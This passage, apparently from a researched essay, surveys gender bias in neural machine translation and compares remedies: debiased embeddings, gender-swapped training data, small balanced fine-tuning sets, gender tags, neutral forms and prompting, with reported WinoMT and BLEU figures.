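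To test whether a translation service's choice of gender can affect someone's opportunities, researchers could translate one ambiguous English profile into Spanish twice, once with masculine and once with feminine forms, and ask recruiters who see only one version to rate the candidate. This experiment would not show whether years of reading about male doctors and female nurses change what people believe about those jobs. For that, researchers would have to expose readers to many skewed or balanced translations and then measure their beliefs, preferably after a delay. Research on generic masculine forms makes such an effect plausible, but its size could differ for readers who already meet the same stereotypes in text written by people.

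## Attempts to correct the bias, and what they reveal about its causes

Attempts to correct gender bias also test explanations of its cause. If stereotyped word vectors lead a translation model to write *el doctor* for a woman, removing the stereotypes from the vectors should make it write *la doctora* more often. Wisniewski and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they changed the training loss, and the gain of two or three points gave their theory only modest support. Other remedies change the vectors, the training text, the input or the instructions.

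### Cleaning the word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a remedy along with their measurements. It takes the gender direction g, scaled to length one, and removes the part of each neutral word's vector w that lies along it:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

A later step in hard debiasing adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. Another method, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors and concentrates the gender information in a single number of each vector.

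Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, started an English-to-Spanish Transformer with such vectors and let training change them further. Their test sentences follow the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk", with "her", "him", "Mary" or "John". The table shows how often "friend" became the feminine *amiga* when it should have. For men, every version was right at least 99.9% of the time.

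| Starting vectors | Where used | "her" | "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary GloVe | Encoder | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary GloVe | Decoder | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary GloVe | Both | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Hard-debiased | Encoder | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Hard-debiased | Decoder | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard-debiased | Both | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 7.7% |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 97.2% | 51.8% |
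| GN-GloVe | Both | 99.6% | 56.4% |

The standard model already handled "her" almost perfectly, so only "Mary" improved. Using ordinary vectors in both the encoder and the decoder raised that score from 69.5% to 90%, so debiasing can account for only the other ten points. The model with hard-debiased vectors in the decoder alone never translated Mary's friend as a woman. With only one training run per configuration, scores that vary this much are weak evidence about the cause of the bias. The occupation also stayed masculine in most of the published examples. Only one of the ten systems translated "refrigeration mechanic" as *mecánica* for a woman.

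*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that debiasing hides gender associations without removing them. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", even if it is no longer closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original leanings in 99.9% of cases before hard debiasing and 92.5% after. With GN-GloVe, the figure was 85.6%.

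Some of that may reflect subject matter rather than stereotype, because the most feminine words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" and the most masculine include "rookie" and "training camp". The result for occupations is harder to explain this way. After hard debiasing, the number of masculine words among an occupation's nearest neighbours still correlated with its original gender leaning at 0.61, down from 0.75.

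A translation model might still ignore associations that a sorting program can find, so the objection needs to be tested on actual translations. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) did this by debiasing the vectors of a trained OPUS-MT model and scoring it on the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences of WinoMT. With the best settings, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.9% in German and from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. Debiasing every token in the vocabulary garbled the translations. The best results came from changing only the occupations that the model stores as single tokens, which make up 59% of occupations in Russian and 83% in German.

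The effect of debiasing also depended on where it was applied. LEACE, a newer method, stops any linear classifier from detecting gender in the vectors. It lowered average accuracy from 48.1% to 43.4% when applied to the encoder's input, but raised accuracy when applied to the decoder. If stereotypes in the English word vectors were the main cause of the bias, debiasing the encoder's input should have helped. The size of the decoder gain is uncertain because the published average of 53.8% is higher than the best results for the three languages allow (50.5%).

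Hard debiasing was also designed for English. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) points out that most occupations in Spanish have two forms, whose vectors differ for grammatical reasons. A method that removed every difference between *doctor* and *doctora* would remove the information a translator needs to choose between them.

### Swapping genders in the training text

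Another remedy adds a copy of each gendered sentence to the training data with the genders swapped, so that "she is an engineer" becomes as common as "he is an engineer". In English, a list of word pairs is nearly enough to make the swaps. In Spanish, four words have to change to turn *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled") into *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*.

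Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that does this in four steps. It analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must follow, and writes their new forms. The third step gives each possible set of grammatical tags m a probability:

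P(m) ∝ product over linked words i, j of φ(mᵢ) × ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The factor ψ is high when two grammatically linked words agree, as a noun and its adjective should, and φ favours leaving a word as it was. The program got 90% of Spanish and 87% of Hebrew word forms right, excluding the noun it started from. But it found only about 74% of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. In phrases like *un ingeniero y escritor* ("an engineer and writer"), it may make *ingeniero* feminine but leave *escritor* masculine, because it cannot detect that both nouns refer to one person.

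The team then trained language models on the enlarged text in four languages. Their measure of stereotyping, a log ratio of masculine to feminine phrases, fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, with the factor ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. In one example, if the published logarithms are natural ones, the original Spanish model favoured *El ingeniero bueno* over *La ingeniera buena* by about 41 to 1, and the new model by about 7 to 1. A model trained on text with the nouns swapped but the agreement not repaired gave the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* about twice the probability of the correct masculine phrase.

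These results support the view that counts in the training text cause part of the skew, but they come from language models. A translation model's training text would need matching swaps in two languages. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) swapped only the gendered English words and had their existing model translate the result. They then trained that model further on the original and swapped sentences together. WinoMT accuracy rose from 60.1% to 64.0% in German and from 49.6% to 52.8% in Spanish, but fell from 51.3% to 48.3% in Hebrew. Further training on only the original gendered sentences did slightly better in Spanish and clearly better in Hebrew. Because a biased model wrote the new translations, a sentence about a woman doctor could still have *el doctor* in its Spanish translation.

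Balancing the training text also assumes that the output will follow it. Niu, Dinu and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful Target Attribute Prediction in Neural Machine Translation*, made an English-to-French model predict each word's gender along with the word. For 353 occupations, they compared how often the model preferred the masculine form with how often that form occurs in the training text. The squared error fell by 11% from 0.037, so the typical gap shrank from about 19 percentage points to 18. The method brings the output closer to the training text without making either less skewed. The masculine form was more common in that text for 325 of the 353 occupations.

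### A few hundred balanced sentences

Saunders and Byrne had far more success with a set of only 388 sentences written for the purpose. The sentences cover 194 occupations and all have the form "The engineer finished his work" or "The engineer finished her work". Continuing a model's training on them takes minutes. The table gives WinoMT accuracy and, after the slash, BLEU on ordinary text.

| Model | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
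|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
| Balanced set, stopped early | 78.3% / 40.8 | 68.6% / 26.7 | 65.7% / 22.9 |
| Balanced set, trained fully | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| Balanced set, with penalty | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |
| Original, gender corrected afterwards | 81.7% / 42.5 | 68.4% / 27.7 | 63.8% / 23.6 |

The loss of BLEU comes from "catastrophic forgetting". A network that sees only one kind of sentence adjusts to it and gets worse at everything else. Saunders and Byrne tried two ways round this. The penalty in the fourth row, called elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change parameters that matter for ordinary translation:

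L′ = L + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Here θⱼ⁰ is the parameter's original value, Fⱼ estimates its importance for the original task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method in the last row doesn't change the original model. That model writes the translation, a program lists the other gendered forms of each word, and the fully trained model chooses among them. This method was a forerunner of the reranking that Saunders, Sallis and Byrne published in 2021. It also works on commercial services without access to their models. It raised the scores of Google's Spanish translations from 53.1% to 68.9% and of SYSTRAN's German ones from 48.6% to 78.4%.

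A third remedy for forgetting is to mix ordinary text into the balanced set. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a study that did this with natural sentences about men and women.

The German model had originally learned from 17.6 million sentence pairs, so 388 more can hardly have taught it German job titles or what "her" means. The model also didn't simply memorise the occupations. When Saunders and Byrne removed every WinoMT occupation from the balanced set and substituted sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work", accuracy still reached 71.2% in German and 64.1% in Spanish. Most of the improvement in those two languages therefore carried over to occupations absent from the balanced set, compared with only about a third in Hebrew.

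This suggests that the model could already use the cue to some extent, but that a masculine prior outweighed it. However, the balanced sentences both weaken the prior and train the model to attend to the pronoun, and the further training changed the encoder as well as the decoder. Repeating the experiment with the encoder frozen would help separate the effects of changes in the encoder from those in the decoder.

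The correction reduced the stereotypes less than the male default. With the set that stopped early, the Hebrew score for men went from 15.1 points above the score for women to 3.3 points below it, while the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences only shrank from 26.4 points to 20.2. In German that gap roughly halved, from 13.4 to 6.5. Including equal numbers of men and women in the text evidently does not remove every association between a gender and a job.

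### Telling the model the gender

Sometimes the input doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, and the simplest remedy is to add it. Vanmassenhove and colleagues put "FEMALE" or "MALE" before every English sentence from the European Parliament to mark the speaker's gender, and trained recurrent encoder-decoders for ten target languages. BLEU rose significantly for French (from 37.8 to 39.3), Italian and Danish, fell significantly for Finnish, and barely changed for the other six.

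Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that the tag affected word choice as well as agreement. If it had only corrected agreement, it should have helped in Spanish and done nothing in Danish, where adjectives and verbs do not agree with the speaker's gender. In French, it should also have helped women much more than men, but the gains were 1.2 points for women and 1.1 for men. The difference was clearer in sentences with "I", at 1.3 points for women and 0.7 for men. Men in the French text used *crois* ("believe") more than women did, which the researchers link to work that finds women's speech less assertive. The tag could therefore make a woman sound less sure of herself in translation than she was in English. It also did not always correct agreement, and one woman was still described with the masculine *embarrassé* ("embarrassed").

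A single gender tag per sentence doesn't work when the sentence mentions two people, such as a doctor and a nurse. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis, 2020) tags individual words instead. During training, each English word carries the grammatical gender of its translation, or "U" for unknown, and the program replaces some tags with "U" at random so that the model can also translate without them. When the model translates new text, a separate program works out whom each pronoun refers to and tags the word for that person with the pronoun's gender. The table gives WinoMT accuracy, with the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in brackets.

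| From English into | No tags | Tags from the program | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% (14.4) | 81.5% (11.1) | 89.0% (1.7) |
| French | 48.6% (11.8) | 74.4% (10.1) | 81.5% (2.8) |
| Latvian | 27.9% (9.6) | 39.3% (18.6) | 42.7% (10.3) |
| Lithuanian | 38.0% (6.5) | 47.2% (5.1) | 52.8% (4.0) |
| Russian | 32.3% (14.1) | 51.4% (15.2) | 55.9% (14.0) |

With correct gender tags on the English nouns, the stereotype gap almost disappears in German and French. The model can write the feminine noun when the English word is tagged as feminine, so most of the stereotyping in these languages must arise when it has to connect "she" with the right noun. The adjective "pretty", which Stanovsky and colleagues placed before the noun, worked as a crude gender tag.

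Tags from the program leave most of that gap in place, and in Latvian they nearly double it, probably because the program is better at identifying whom a pronoun refers to when the pronoun fits the stereotype. If so, the bias now comes from the program meant to correct it rather than from the translator.

In Russian, by contrast, the system wrote 2.5 masculine forms for every feminine one even with correct tags, and the stereotype gap did not change. Either the decoder's prior can outweigh an explicit label, or the test counts masculine nouns that Russian speakers normally use for women.

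Someone also has to supply the gender tags. A program can infer them from pronouns, or users can state their own gender. The tagged parliamentary data existed only because the speakers were on record, and the review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warns that collecting such information can be expensive. When a single sentence mentions an unnamed professor, there may be no gender information to collect.

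### Neutral and non-binary forms

When a person's gender is unknown, a translation service can show both forms, as Google Translate does for short queries, or avoid the choice. In Italian, avoiding it may mean rephrasing the sentence or using a new ending such as *-ə*. According to the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, the large online translation services could not, with rare exceptions, handle new English pronouns such as "xe" or produce gender-inclusive translations. Large language models did better. Given short instructions and a few examples, some showed promising results in rephrasing neutrally or using the new Italian endings, but performance varied widely and the models still handled masculine and feminine forms better.

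Some models need only a few examples to produce these forms, which suggests that they can build them but rarely do so unprompted. The scarcity of these forms in the training text would explain both why the models rarely use them and why errors remain.

A better model would not settle which form to use. One survey in the review found that people disagree about how to translate English neopronouns, and institutions in some countries resist neutral wording. A neutral translation of "The doctor finished her shift" would also be wrong, because it would omit the doctor's gender, which "her" indicates.

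### Prompts, instructions and preferences

A prompt can serve the same purpose for a language model as a tag. In tests by Merx and colleagues, Gemma 3 did much better when the prompt stated the gender, though it still made errors.

In tests by Manna and colleagues, training on translation instructions improved the translation of minimal pairs, even though it was not designed to reduce gender bias. It did much less to reduce the masculine default.

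The evidence on preference training comes from chat and stories. OpenAI's models stereotyped users by name less often after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3's later training added female characters but left the ranking of occupations unchanged. These experiments do not show whether preference training would help a translation model connect "her" with "doctor".

### Is there a technical fix?

Of the 133 papers that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 51 proposed a remedy. Ten trained models on specially prepared data, nine fine-tuned existing models, ten rewrote finished translations and seven intervened while the model was translating. Savoldi and colleagues found "no clear winner" among them and argue that there is probably no single technical fix. They did not pool the results, and could hardly have done so, because researchers tested their remedies on different sentences and often in only a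 few languages. English–German appears in 58 of the papers.

The argument rests partly on disappointing scores, but Savoldi and colleagues also give two reasons that no experiment with a new model could refute: people do not agree on what an unbiased system would do, and language and social norms keep changing.

The search for papers ended in December 2024, and later results affect the verdict in different ways. Translation has improved where the source states the gender. In the review's August 2024 test of an Italian sentence about a male "sexy dancer", DeepL and Google Translate made him a woman in German, while ChatGPT and Gemini kept him a man. In the natural sentences of *ConGA*, TowerInstruct seldom used masculine forms for women. It did far worse on minimal pairs, but it is a small model, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do much better. Because the source determines the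 correct gender in these cases, better models and training could in principle remove nearly all such errors.

Newer models have changed less in cases where the source leaves the gender open. Even GPT-5 used masculine forms more often in the Basque study. More training cannot reveal a person's gender if the text doesn't indicate it, so somebody has to decide whether the service should ask, show both forms, write neutrally or follow the user's stated preference. Savoldi and colleagues note that following a stated preference means storing sensitive information about gender.
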